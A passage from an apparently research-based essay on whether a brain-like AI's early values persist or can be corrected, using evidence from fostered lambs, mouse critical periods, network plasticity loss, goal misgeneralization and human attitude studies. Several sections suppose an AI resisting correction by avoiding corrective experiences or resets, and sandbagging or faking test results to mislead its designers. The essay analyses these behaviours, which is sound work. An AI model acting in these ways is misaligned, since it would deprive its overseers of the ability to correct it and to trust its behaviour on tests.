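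As with other kinds of goal preservation, whether the AI's designers should welcome this behaviour depends on the value being preserved. An AI that cared about people might refuse to practise manipulating them, in case it came to enjoy doing so. An AI that liked being thanked might avoid being thanked for repairs that didn't work. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, calls something similar "exploration hacking". Byrnes finds the name misleadingly negative because the behaviour is sometimes good.

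If an AI never admits its mistakes, designers cannot tell from this alone whether it has a mistaken aversion to admitting them or is protecting its values from change. They could arrange for it to admit a few mistakes and reward it for doing so. A mistaken aversion should then weaken, but an AI that foresaw this effect would have a reason to avoid the exercise.

### Who chooses an AI's experience

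Designers could give a brain-like AI much more varied experience than any person gets. If a thousand copies shared one value function and each had one opportunity a day to admit a mistake, exploring 1 per cent of the time would produce about ten admissions a day. The mistaken aversion that took one AI two and a half years to lose would disappear in a day. Designers could also assign experiences, as Liquin and Gopnik did with the blocks. And because the reward function is code, they could sometimes run it on simulated outcomes of actions the AI had rejected, as the bean game showed players the effect of beans they had turned down.

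All this requires the designers to know what is missing. A mistaken aversion may be harder to notice than a mistaken liking, because it leads the AI to avoid certain behaviour, whereas a mistaken liking keeps producing bad results. The designers might have to list the kinds of behaviour that the corrected reward function would score highly and check which ones the AI has never tried.

Drives that respond to thoughts could help, since the AI might receive a reward for just considering an apology. But a thought with a low value tends to fade before the AI has considered it for long, so the AI's values also restrict what it explores in thought.

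Designers have the most control over an AI's experience during training, when they set the tasks. Once the AI works on its own for months, it increasingly chooses its own projects, places and company, and its experience may narrow to what it already likes. To measure how much this matters, researchers could give two groups of artificial agents the same early values and then the same corrected reward function. One group would choose its own experiences, while the other would have to go through the full range. If only the second group's values changed, the first group must have kept its values because it missed the correcting experiences. If neither group's values changed, the second group would be having the right experiences and failing to learn from them.

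## Does the learning system stay able to change?

An agent can keep its old values even after experiences that should change them. Its mechanism for updating values may have stopped working, much as many adults can no longer pick up a new accent. Or the mechanism may still work, but the agent takes steps to prevent the updates. A designer who corrects a drive and sees no change can't tell from that result which has happened. Repairing the learning mechanism should help an agent that has only lost the ability to update, but an agent that is protecting its values would have a reason to avoid the repair.

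Researchers can test whether animals and artificial networks become less able to learn. Much of what they have found concerns perception or skill. A kitten that spends certain early weeks with one eye closed may see poorly through that eye for life, and some birds can learn new songs only in their first weeks. Frankenhuis and Walasek (2019), in *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods*, define a sensitive period as a time of life when an experience shapes a trait more than it would at other times. Biologists usually call it a critical period if the trait can't change at all afterwards. Studies of children who went without care early in life suggest that people may have such periods too.

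These findings may not apply to values, because a bird that can no longer learn songs might still learn whom to like. A few experiments have tested such preferences directly.

### Lambs raised by goats

In 1992 the neuroscientist Keith Kendrick and his colleague John Skinner began testing whether mothers influence whom their offspring later find attractive. They had goats foster 21 newborn lambs and sheep foster 18 newborn kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*. The young animals grew up in mixed groups, so they always had company of their own species. For comparison, the same groups included lambs and kids raised by their own mothers.

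Fostering changed some behaviours but not others. Lambs with goat mothers played and groomed more than lambs usually do, and kids with sheep mothers played and groomed less than kids usually do. Both groups still climbed, browsed and called like their own species.

Once mature, the animals chose every day among tethered sheep and goats of both sexes. The males almost always chose to socialise and mate with their foster mother's species. The females' preferences shifted less. In a public lecture, *Is having a good parent more important than having good genes?*, Kendrick (2002) says they chose sheep and goats about equally. The comparison animals had known both species from birth but chose only their own, so familiarity alone can't explain the result.

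The experimenters then moved the fostered animals into flocks of their own species and retested them each year. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) reports that the males' preferences were virtually unchanged after three years (four in Kendrick's lecture). Within one or two years, the females were mating only with their own species, though they kept some social interest in the other. *Mothers determine sexual preferences* (Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues, 1998) had called the effect on females "totally reversible", which was slightly too strong.

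These results show a difference in values rather than skills, because the males could mate with their own species, and sometimes did, especially when they had no other option, but they preferred other mates. Males and females had the same kind of upbringing and later lived in the same kind of flock, yet early experience had a lasting effect only on the males. This fits the view that lasting values depend on how the learner is built. The 2001 paper attributes the difference to sex hormones acting on the brain before birth or soon after. Castrating males within two days of birth weakened their social preference only slightly.

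But did the fostered males have the experiences that should have corrected them? Kendrick mentions that sheep can keep food preferences learned from their mothers for three years without tasting the food again. Like the example of the girl who never eats another olive, this shows only that a preference can last when nothing challenges it. The fostered males' preferences are harder to explain this way.

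Suppose a ram raised by a goat values goats at 10 and sheep at 4, but his drives would reward him equally, at 10, for either. Under the simple update rule, three years among sheep could raise the value of sheep to 10 but would leave the value of goats unchanged, so he should end up nearly indifferent. His lack of contact with goats therefore explains why he still likes them, but not why he still strongly prefers them to sheep.

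Perhaps his liking for sheep hardly grew because that part of his learning could no longer change. Or his upbringing may have changed what his drives respond to, so that a goat's face brought him a larger innate reward. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and its groups were small, with 39 animals divided by sex and species.

### A window that closes for company but not for cocaine

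Nardou, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *Oxytocin-dependent reopening of a social reward learning critical period with MDMA*, studied a simpler liking in mice. Their test has four steps:

1. A mouse spends 30 minutes in a box with two kinds of bedding, and the experimenters record how long it stays on each.
2. It lives with other mice on one kind of bedding for 24 hours.
3. It lives alone on the other kind for 24 hours.
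4. It returns to the box. If it now spends more time on the bedding from step 2, it has learned to like that bedding because of the company.

The experimenters tested more than 300 male mice at 14 ages, from 3 to 16 weeks. Learning from company peaked at 42 days of age and had disappeared by 98 days, and females showed much the same pattern. When the reward was cocaine, however, mice learned as well at 98 days as at 42, so the older mice could still form new likings, but not from company.

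The likely mechanism involves oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a signal in the brain. In the nucleus accumbens, a region important for reward, oxytocin causes a lasting weakening of certain connections between neurons. This effect was much weaker in 90-day-old mice than in 40-day-old ones. The drug MDMA, or ecstasy, triggers the release of oxytocin, so the experimenters gave adult mice a single dose and tested them two days later. The 11 mice that received MDMA learned to prefer the social bedding, while the 13 that received salt water did not. The drug's effect began within six hours, lasted at least two weeks and was gone by four weeks. Mice that received the drug while isolated did not regain the ability to learn this preference.

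Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023), in *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, found that four other drugs did the same, in groups of 9 to 18 mice. The longer a drug's effects last in people, the longer the mice stayed able to learn:

| Drug | Mice could still learn after | They could not after | Duration of the drug's effects in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 2 days | 1 week | ½–2 hours |
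| Psilocybin | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 3–6 hours |
| MDMA | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 3–6 hours |
| LSD | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 8–10 hours |
| Ibogaine | 4 weeks (the last test) | – | 36–72 hours |

The drugs restored oxytocin's power to change connections, but the mice's experience determined which bedding they learned to like. If engineers reopened learning in a brain-like AI, they would likewise have to supply the right rewards, and the AI could pick up bad values as easily as good ones.

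The window may also narrow without closing. Harda, Chrószcz and colleagues (2022), in *Establishment of a social conditioned place preference paradigm*, repeated the two-day training with female mice in another laboratory and found a similar decline, with mice learning at 8 weeks of age but not at 14 weeks. However, the 14-week-olds did learn when the training lasted six days and their companions were sisters they had lived with since birth. Six days of training with unrelated companions had no effect, even if the mice had shared a cage for eight weeks.

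A lower learning rate in adults would explain why longer training helped, because a short test can miss slow learning. Suppose the rate is 0.3 in a young mouse and 0.1 in an adult. One day of company would move the young mouse's value 30 per cent of the way to the true reward and the adult's 10 per cent. The six-day version includes three days of company, which would move the adult's value 27 per cent of the way.

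Later work from the same laboratory found nearly the reverse of the original pattern. In *Adolescent mice exhibit lower reward sensitivity than adults*, Misiołek, Chrószcz and colleagues (2025) report that after six days of training with littermates, 71 per cent of adults showed an above-average shift towards the social bedding, against 39 per cent of mice in mid-adolescence and 46 per cent in late adolescence. The adults' advantage was not statistically significant when the analysis covered only mice that had initially preferred the other bedding. *Changes in social reward across adolescence in male mice* (2025) also reports that the company of siblings becomes less rewarding in mid-adolescence but recovers by late adolescence. Misiołek and colleagues point out that human teenagers also turn from their families towards their peers, so the results may depend on which mice provide the company.

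The bedding test alone can't show whether older mice learn less from company or enjoy it less. When a value starts at zero, the first update equals the learning rate times the reward, so a mouse that finds company worth 10 and learns at a rate of 0.03 makes the same update, 0.3, as one that finds it worth 3 and learns at 0.1. Nardou and colleagues' recordings from brain tissue favour the explanation that older mice learn less. The distinction would matter to an engineer, who would have to raise a learning rate if the system learned too little and strengthen a drive if the reward were too weak.

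The mouse studies concern a simple value, a liking for one kind of bedding. They test whether a new liking can form, not whether an old one can change. Their most useful result for the dispute is probably the contrast with cocaine. If it holds up, an agent's values need not all become fixed at the same time, because learning from one drive can fade while learning from another continues.

### When evolution should close a window

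Evolution can adjust how flexible an animal is. Frankenhuis and Walasek describe soapberry bugs in Oklahoma, where storms kill bugs at random and the ratio of males to females varies. Males there guard their mates more closely when they have many rivals. In Florida the ratio is stable, and males guard just as closely when experimenters change it.

Biologists build mathematical models of development to explain why flexibility might also change with age. *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* summarises an early one by Willem Frankenhuis and Karthik Panchanathan. In their model, a young animal doesn't know whether its surroundings are safe or dangerous, but they stay the same throughout its development. At each step it can either look for a clue or grow a little towards one adult form, such as a fast body or an armoured one. The best strategy is to gather clues first and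 then grow, so experience matters most early in life.

A small calculation shows why a changing world would favour a different strategy. Suppose an animal must find out whether the local food is seeds or fruit. It begins with even odds, and each day it gets a clue that is right 80 per cent of the time. It sees four clues for seeds in a row, followed by one for fruit. If it reasons correctly, its confidence that the food is seeds goes as follows:

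| | The food never changes | The food has a 10% chance of changing each day |
|---|---|---|
| After the first clue (seeds) | 80% | 80% |
| After the fourth clue (seeds) | 99.6% | 96% |
| After the fifth clue (fruit) | 98.5% | 62% |

The fifth clue makes almost no difference in the stable world, so the animal would lose little by ignoring it there, but it would be foolish to ignore it in the changing world.

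Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2022), in *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment*, modelled animals that develop in ten irreversible steps. They calculated the best strategy for many rates of environmental change and many levels of clue reliability. Then they simulated pairs of identical animals, separated each pair at some age and gave one twin the opposite clues from then on. They used the difference between the adult twins to measure how flexible the animals had been at the age of separation. Sensitive periods appeared at the beginning, in the middle and near the end of development, but some flexibility always remained. An earlier paper by the same group, *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies* (2021), examines another reason for late sensitive periods such as adolescence, which is that clues may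 become more or less reliable with age.

The 2022 model covers only development before adulthood. It assumes adults can't adjust at all, so it can't show whether evolution would keep them flexible. It also deals only with traits that suit an animal to its surroundings, which may or may not include values.

Even so, the reasoning might explain the fostered rams. Outside an experiment, a lamb's mother is almost always a sheep, so her face is a nearly perfect clue to what a suitable mate looks like, and a ram gains little by staying open to correction. This is a guess. Frankenhuis and Walasek note that nobody had yet modelled sensitive periods for features of the world that never vary.

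A reward function that engineers expect to correct is like a food supply that may change. If they let a brain-like AI's learning rate fall towards zero because they assume its reward function is final, they are designing the AI for a stable world. They might lower the rate deliberately to protect good values, or merely because falling rates make training smoother.

### Networks that stop learning

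Artificial neural networks can lose the ability to learn even if nobody lowers the learning rate. Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues described one form of this in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. In an extreme version of the experiment, they trained the robot's network 100,000 times on its first 100 experiences before continuing as usual. The network failed to recover even after hundreds of thousands of new experiences.

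A fresh network learned well from the data that a badly affected network had collected, so the data did not cause the problem. In the bean game, by contrast, players formed mistaken aversions because they lacked information. The researchers' remedy was to reset part or all of the network from time to time while keeping its stored experiences. Performance dropped after each reset, then recovered and often ended up higher than before.

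Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) that networks can also lose their ability to learn gradually. They trained a network to tell apart two kinds of picture, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs. In one version, accuracy fell from about 89 per cent on an early pair to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, roughly what a much simpler network achieves. They also trained a simulated ant to walk on a floor whose friction changed every two million steps. With a standard learning algorithm, the ant did well at first and then got steadily worse.

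One way a network can lose its ability to change is that some of its neurons stop learning. Many artificial neurons output zero whenever their total input is negative. Training changes a neuron's incoming connections in proportion to how much a small change in them would affect its output. Suppose an update leaves a neuron with a total input of −5 in every situation. A small change to its connections would still leave the output at zero, so training no longer changes them, even if the learning rate is still 0.1. Dohare and colleagues kept their networks flexible by continually resetting a few of the least useful neurons.

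By 2026 engineers had several ways to preserve plasticity. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) lists resetting unused neurons, adding new connections, adjusting the rule that sets the size of each update, and normalising the signals between layers to keep them within a workable range. These remedies don't always combine well. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added random noise to three simulated movement tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, but resets worked better alone than with normalisation.

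Bordne and Biedenkapp also found that networks lost plasticity fastest early in training. If a brain-like AI did the same, its first values would form while its ability to revise them was shrinking fastest. In their hardest noisy tasks, though, the main problem was instability in temporal-difference learning, where an error in one prediction can spread to others.

*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out that most earlier experiments switched tasks abruptly. Networks can keep their plasticity when the world changes gradually, and blending an old task into a new one greatly reduces the damage that an abrupt switch would cause. Designers who wanted to change the reward for flattery from +10 to −2 might therefore lower it in small steps, although the AI would keep receiving faulty rewards in the meantime.

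In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers have not clearly identified what causes plasticity loss. They found that the amount of randomness in an agent's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. Exploration may therefore affect later correction by influencing both which experiences an agent has and how well it can learn from them.

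All these network experiments concern skills rather than values. The robot always received rewards for running, and it ran badly because it had learned badly, not because its goal had changed. A network that loses plasticity can also lose what it learned first, because new training can overwrite old learning (catastrophic forgetting). Such an AI might therefore lose its early values without acquiring the corrected ones.

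A brain-like AI with a general loss of plasticity would also be bad at learning new facts and jobs. Its developers would notice and have a commercial reason to fix it. They might not notice a loss confined to one drive, like the one in the mice, because the AI would keep learning everything else.

### The coin at the end of the level

A network can also keep a mistaken goal while its learning works properly. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using the video game CoinRun. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. When they moved the coin after training, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, so its skills had carried over. It had apparently learned to value reaching the end instead of the coin.

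Like the imagined AI that valued being thanked, the agent had never met a case where the two goals led to different rewards. Langosco and colleagues then found that moving the coin in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels made agents much better at going for it.

This result is encouraging, but the agents in this test met moved coins throughout their training. It therefore shows how little variety designers need to prevent a mistaken goal, but not how easily they can remove one. To test removal, researchers could train an agent until it reliably ran to the end, then start moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels and count how many levels the agent played before its behaviour changed. They could then repeat the test with agents that had trained for longer. If those agents took much longer to change but could still learn a new game quickly, the goal itself would have become harder to change.

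Language models provide some evidence about whether values persist through later training. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Mehar Bhatia and colleagues tracked the opinions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed during training. Training the models to imitate example answers largely settled which values they expressed. Later training on pairs of answers, with one marked as better, rarely changed those values. But the two answers in a pair often express similar values, so this later training may have done little to push the models toward different ones. Values can also shift quickly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, after which it gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code. Neither result transfers well to a brain-like AI. A language model has already learned from human writing how many kinds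 of people talk, so later training may only change which of them it imitates. A brain-like AI would not start with this knowledge of how people talk.

### Telling inability from resistance

If a brain-like AI kept an old value after its designers had corrected a drive, they could start by teaching it something unrelated, such as a new board game. An AI with a general loss of plasticity would learn the game badly. But an AI that learned it well might still have lost the ability to learn from one particular drive, as the older mice seemed to. The designers would therefore also have to use the corrected drive to teach it a new liking, for something it had no opinion about. They could then give it experiences that contradicted the old value:

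| Why the old value remains | Learns a new game | Forms a new liking from the corrected drive | Old value changes when the designers supply contrary experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| General loss of plasticity | Badly | Badly | Hardly |
| Closed window for one drive | Yes | No | No |
| Missing experiences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resistance | Yes | Probably | Only if the AI can't prevent it |

The remedies also differ. Resetting neurons or raising the learning rate could help in the first two cases. In the third, either step would be unnecessary and might erase good values along with the bad one. An AI that was resisting correction would try to prevent a reset for the same reason, unless it was corrigible. The easiest case would be the one where designers had paused the updates themselves, since they could restart them.

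The last row is also the least reliable, because an AI that understood the test could fake the results. It might play the board game badly on purpose so that its designers blamed a worn-out network, or act as if its old value had changed when it had not. The designers would do better to examine the value function directly, comparing the scores it gives to the same plans before and after each experience. If the scores moved as the update rule predicts but the AI behaved as before, its learning system would be working, and the designers would have to look in its plans for the cause of the unchanged behavior.

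## Do people's early values survive into adult life?

Both sides of the dispute cite evidence from people, because people are the only example of general intelligence with learned values that anyone can follow from childhood to old age. But psychologists have to infer a person's values from behavior and survey answers, whereas engineers might one day read an AI's values directly from its value function.

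### Separating genes from upbringing

Children resemble their parents partly because they inherit their genes and partly because they grow up in their homes. To separate the two, researchers compare identical twins, who share practically all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. The simplest method assumes that a shared home makes both kinds of twins equally alike. It then divides the differences between people into three parts:

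- *Genes* account for twice the gap between the identical twins' correlation and the fraternal twins' correlation.
- *Shared upbringing*, meaning whatever makes children from the same home alike, accounts for the rest of the identical twins' correlation.
- *Everything else* accounts for what remains, which is 1 minus the identical twins' correlation. It includes separate friends, luck and errors in measurement.

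Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, quote twin correlations from earlier research on two political attitudes. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for obedience and established conventions, and social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups ranking above others. The simple method gives these results:

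| Attitude | Identical twins' correlation | Fraternal twins' correlation | Genes | Shared upbringing | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | 0.88 | 0.60 | 56% | 32% | 12% |
| Social dominance | 0.66 | 0.62 | 8% | 58% | 34% |

The figures for upbringing are probably too high, because people tend to marry those who think like them. The twins' mothers and fathers correlated at 0.45 on authoritarianism, so fraternal twins may share more than half of the relevant genes. When researchers allowed for this, the share for upbringing shrank. Most of what remained came from influences on the twins' own generation, such as shared friends, rather than from their parents.

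Adoption studies avoid this problem. Byrnes reports in *Heritability* that unrelated children who grow up in one home are usually no more alike in personality as adults than strangers are, so the home probably did little to make them alike. But adoption agencies don't place children at random, and researchers can't learn much from either method about kinds of upbringing that hardly any children receive.

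### Leaving home

If people's values are reshaped throughout life, upbringing should affect children while they live with their parents, and the effect should fade afterwards. A study of adults alone can't test this, because finding no effect in adults could mean either that the effect faded or that it never existed.

In *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (2009), Hatemi, Funk and colleagues combined surveys that followed twins through childhood and adolescence with surveys of adult twins. They found no genetic influence on political attitudes before adulthood. The influence of shared upbringing grew between the ages of 9 and 17. In the early twenties, a sizeable genetic influence appeared among those who had left their parents' home, and it remained stable throughout adult life.

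This is some of the best human evidence that values can be reshaped throughout life. The link with leaving home suggests that day-to-day family life had been sustaining the teenagers' attitudes. If those attitudes had already become fixed, moving out should have made little difference.

But a boy of fifteen may repeat his father's opinions about taxes without caring much about taxes. If he drops them at university, he has stopped repeating opinions rather than lost a value.

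The pattern also doesn't appear for every attitude. Kandler and colleagues studied 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27, and expected genes to matter more in the older groups. For both authoritarianism and social dominance, genetic influence didn't differ significantly between the age groups. To the researchers' surprise, environments that only the twins shared had a larger effect on authoritarianism in adults than in adolescents. Their test was weak, though, because they measured each attitude with only four questions, whose answers didn't agree closely with one another, and compared different people at different ages instead of following the same people. They note that earlier studies of conservatism and general left–right views found genetic influence increasing after adolescence.

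### From genes to drives

Byrnes explains the increase by supposing that people inherit somewhat different innate drives. If those drives keep reshaping values for life, people with similar drives will end up living and thinking in similar ways, even if they grew up in different homes.

This takes time. Byrnes imagines Alice, whose drives would make her sympathetic to authoritarian ideas, but who never hears an argument for them in her sheltered childhood. As an adult she reads more, moves around and meets people who hold such views, and their arguments appeal to her. (He admits that nobody knows what sort of drive would have this effect.)

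In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used similar findings to argue that shard theory comes too close to treating people as blank slates. The theory traces human values to experience acting on simple innate rewards. Miller pointed out that genetic influence on behaviour tends to increase with age. He also cited brain studies that found genetic influence on every region, including the cortex, whose fine detail shard theory treats as initially random.

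Byrnes replied that genes can give each part of the cortex a tendency to learn certain kinds of pattern without supplying the patterns. A man might like a brand of chocolate, a particular river, his neighbour Dani and 5,000 other things. He has only about 25,000 genes, so he can't have a separate gene for each liking. Genes probably affect his senses of taste and beauty, and he learns the specific likings from experience. Another reader suggested that people also inherit different settings for learning, such as the strength of their curiosity or how long each part of the cortex stays easy to change.

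These replies answer Miller's objection, but only by showing that heritability is compatible with many theories. That also weakens Byrnes's own inference, because genes can affect adult behaviour without changing anyone's drives. A reader of *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* gave the example of someone who inherits a small, weak body. Aggressive people are more dangerous to him than to others, so he may learn to be more fearful even if his drives are the same as everyone else's.

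Weak effects of shared upbringing don't rule out lock-in either. Suppose a dog bites one of two brothers when he is six, while the other makes friends with a dog. If the first fears dogs for life and the second always loves them, both have kept an early value. But the experiences made the brothers different, so a twin or adoption study would count them under "everything else", which typically accounts for about half of the differences between adults. A participant in an online discussion with Byrnes made a similar point about parents. If two children grow up in a cult, one might lose the ability to think critically and the other might become a determined sceptic. Their upbringing would have affected both for life without making them alike.

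Heritability also measures only how much genes explain the differences between people. Genes build arms, but nearly everybody has two, and accidents probably explain most of the exceptions, so the number of arms a person has is not very heritable. Similarly, if a company built a thousand brain-like AIs with the same reward function, that function could not explain any differences between them, however strongly it shaped them all.

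For the same reason, studies of ordinary homes can't show how an extraordinary one would affect a child. Byrnes gives the example of David Burns, a well-known therapist who teaches people to manage their emotions. A child adopted and raised by Burns might be less prone to depression for life. Twin and adoption studies provide almost no evidence about this, because so few parents have his skills.

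### Following the same people for years

Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, test more directly whether values last. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, analysed 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from a large American survey that interviewed people three times, at two-year intervals.

Researchers can separate real changes of mind from answers that merely vary by asking people the same question three times. Suppose a man rates his agreement with a statement as 2 out of 5, and two years later as 4. If he has changed his mind, the best guess for his third answer is 4, but if his answers vary around a settled opinion of about 3, the best guess is 3. Researchers can then check which guess is more accurate across many people.

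The results were mixed but gave somewhat more support to the view that opinions are settled. Most changes were short-lived or came from measurement error. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile issues. Kiley and Vaisey later applied another method to more than 500 questions and found stronger evidence for settled opinions.

But four years may be too short to detect slow change. An opinion that drifts by 0.05 points a year moves only 0.2 points in four years, but 1.5 points in thirty. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six panels that ran for much longer. It notes growing evidence that major life transitions change people's attitudes, and proposes a model that allows for both early imprinting and later change.

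Other long-term studies also find a mixture of stability and change. Ludeke and Krueger (2013) cite a study that measured authoritarianism in first-year university students and again 18 years later. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.59, so the first could account for about a third of the differences in the second (0.59 squared is 0.35). Measurement error would lower the correlation, but the result still leaves room for a good deal of real change. *Political attitudes develop independently of personality traits* (2015) reports that political attitudes are often more stable than the personality traits that supposedly explain them.

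*Personality Stability and Change* (2022), which combines results from about 178,000 people, found that the stability of personality increased until young adulthood and then levelled off, with little evidence of a further increase after 25. Stability here means that people keep their positions relative to one another. If the most sociable person in a class at fifteen is still the most sociable at forty, she has kept her position, even if everyone in the class has become less sociable.

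Average levels of personality traits can still change a lot. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) analysed eight long-running surveys with about 167,000 participants. They estimated that people are much less extraverted at 90 than at 15 and moderately more conscientious. Of the 32 characteristics measured on a scale, the importance people attach to religion changed least in total over the years. Religious importance is closer to a value than extraversion is, but an average can hide individual changes, such as when as many people find religion as lose it.

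None of these studies can show whether a stable value is locked in. By 25, a woman may have tried most of the common ways of living and settled on the ones her drives reward. Her values would then stay the same because the rewards no longer change them. A locked-in value would look the same until the rewards changed.

One twin study fits this explanation. According to PsyPost's *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology*, researchers surveyed 2,471 pairs of adult twins three times between 2009 and 2019. Genes and environment both helped keep political views stable, while changes came mainly from the environment. If drives stay roughly constant in adults, they should keep values steady, and new circumstances should cause most of the changes. But a locked-in value would also be stable, so the study doesn't settle the question. Better evidence would come from people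 whose circumstances changed completely after their first values formed.

### Children who left the orphanages

After Romania's communist government fell in 1989, families abroad adopted many children from the country's orphanages, where staff had given them little individual attention. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 of these children, who joined British families before they were four, and compared them with 52 adoptees born in Britain.

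In 2017 Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues reported how the children adopted from orphanages were doing as young adults. Those who had spent less than six months in an orphanage had about as few problems as the British-born adoptees. Those who had stayed longer were more likely to be inattentive and overactive, to have traits resembling autism and to be too friendly with strangers, and these differences had lasted since childhood. Many of them had also scored low on intelligence tests as children but had largely caught up by adulthood. About a fifth of those who had stayed longer had no marked problems at any age.

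Being too friendly with strangers is the most relevant of these results because it concerns whom a child wants to be close to. In an orphanage where the staff keep changing, a child might learn to seek attention from any adult nearby. British adoptive parents then gave the children years of reasons to prefer particular people, yet the tendency survived in some of them, although simple value updates should have made it fade.

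But severe deprivation also affects how the brain grows, and may have changed the children's drives or their ability to learn. Their behaviour could have lasted for that reason, even if no particular value was locked in. The adopted children who had stayed longest may also have differed from the others from the start.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project dealt with the second problem by taking 136 children aged 6 to 31 months living in institutions and randomly assigning half of them to foster families. At three and a half, 49 per cent of the foster group were securely attached to their caregiver, compared with 18 per cent of the other group. Children who moved before the age of two did better than those who moved later, which suggests a sensitive period, though the researchers did not randomise the age at which children moved.

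In 2015 Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported that, at about 12, boys in the project's foster group were less callous than boys in the other group. They found no significant effect when they analysed boys and girls together, so the result needs caution. In a separate study of identical twins, Rebecca Waller and colleagues found that the twin whose parents were harsher tended to be more callous and aggressive. But Byrnes suspects that parents react to difficult children more than they create them. The Bucharest result helps with this dispute over cause and effect because the children's behaviour couldn't have influenced which group they joined.

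Even so, many of the boys placed in foster care went on living in families for years, and those families may have kept rewarding kindness. The experiment shows that upbringing can affect how much a boy cares about others, but it doesn't show that the effect would last without continued support.

Crime raises the same difficulty. A study of national records attributed 26 per cent of the differences in property, violent and drug offences to shared upbringing, far more than most studies find for adult personality. But it covered offences from childhood to about the age of 20, when many people still live with their parents. Byrnes accepts that upbringing has large effects during those years. He would expect the effects to fade later, although a criminal record could prolong them by keeping a young man among other offenders.

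### When a whole society changes its mind

Byrnes's best cultural example is American opinion on same-sex marriage, which shifted faster than one generation replaces another. Survey figures give a rough estimate of how many people changed their minds.

Gallup found that 27 per cent of Americans thought the law should recognise same-sex marriages in 1996, and 71 per cent in 2023. Roughly half of the adults in 2023 were already adults in 1996. Suppose that 30 per cent of this older half supported same-sex marriage in 1996, slightly more than the average for that year because the oldest adults, who were less supportive, had died by 2023. If none of the older half had changed their minds, even unanimous support among younger adults would have brought the total to only 65 per cent, less than the 71 per cent Gallup found.

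Support among younger adults was not unanimous. If 80 per cent of them were in support, 62 per cent of the older half must have been too, for a total of 71. On these assumptions, about a third of the older adults, on net, changed from opposition to support. The sociologist Dawn Baunach, who analysed survey answers from 1988 to 2006, also concluded that most of the change in that period came from people changing their views.

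This is consistent with Kiley and Vaisey, who found more lasting change on high-profile issues like same-sex marriage. It also shows that many people can abandon an attitude they have held since childhood.

In a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center, 28 per cent of supporters of same-sex marriage said they had changed their minds, and the most common reason they gave was knowing somebody who was gay. This fits Byrnes's theory well. When a woman learns that her nephew is gay, her affection for him creates an innate reward that works against her old opinion. But she may have valued fairness and family all along and merely learned that her opinion conflicted with them, in which case a deeper value survived and overturned a shallower one.

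### Defaults, rare options and everyday conduct

Some effects of upbringing do last, and Byrnes offers two explanations. The first is that childhood sets defaults. He cites a 2012 study by Peter Hatemi and Rose McDermott in which shared upbringing strongly affected which party people identified with, but not how liberal or conservative they were.

This division may be too simple. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. Parents influenced most of the seven attitudes it measured, through upbringing as well as genes. The effects of upbringing were largest for political orientation and belief in equality, while those of genes were largest for religiousness and social liberalism. So upbringing can still affect people's substantive views more than a decade after they leave home.

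Byrnes's second explanation is that childhood makes people aware of options. About one American in 100,000 lives in the small town of Churubusco, Indiana. Someone who grew up there is far more likely than other Americans to live there as an adult, because she knows what the town is like and how to manage there, while most other people have never considered it. This can be true even if her parents did not make her love the town.

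Swedish studies of adoptees may show early values lasting into adult life. *It Runs in the Family* reports strong effects of upbringing on whether adoptees stand for political office, and mentions parents' example as one possible reason. Few people think of standing, so having a mother on the local council could make a large difference. Voting is harder to explain this way, because every adult knows about it. Yet *Prebirth Factors, Postbirth Factors, and Voting* finds that adoptees are more likely to vote if their adoptive parents do, especially when their biological mothers don't. A habit of voting may last because it takes little effort and little happens to discourage it.

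Byrnes contrasts such cases with dishonesty, vanity and other behavior that everyone thinks of on their own. By adulthood, he says, people have had about 200,000 hours to try these out, and they keep the ones they like. If he is right, teaching a child to be honest has a lasting effect only if honesty turns out to suit her drives, whereas teaching her needlework may give her a lifelong hobby that she would never have found alone.

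The evidence only partly fits this prediction. As he would expect, shared upbringing has little lasting effect on personality and more on party, religion and unusual occupations. But adoptive parents seem to influence their children's belief in equality for decades, even though it is neither a default label nor an obscure option. There is surprisingly little research on how long values such as honesty and loyalty last, compared with research on politics and personality.

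### An AI's childhood

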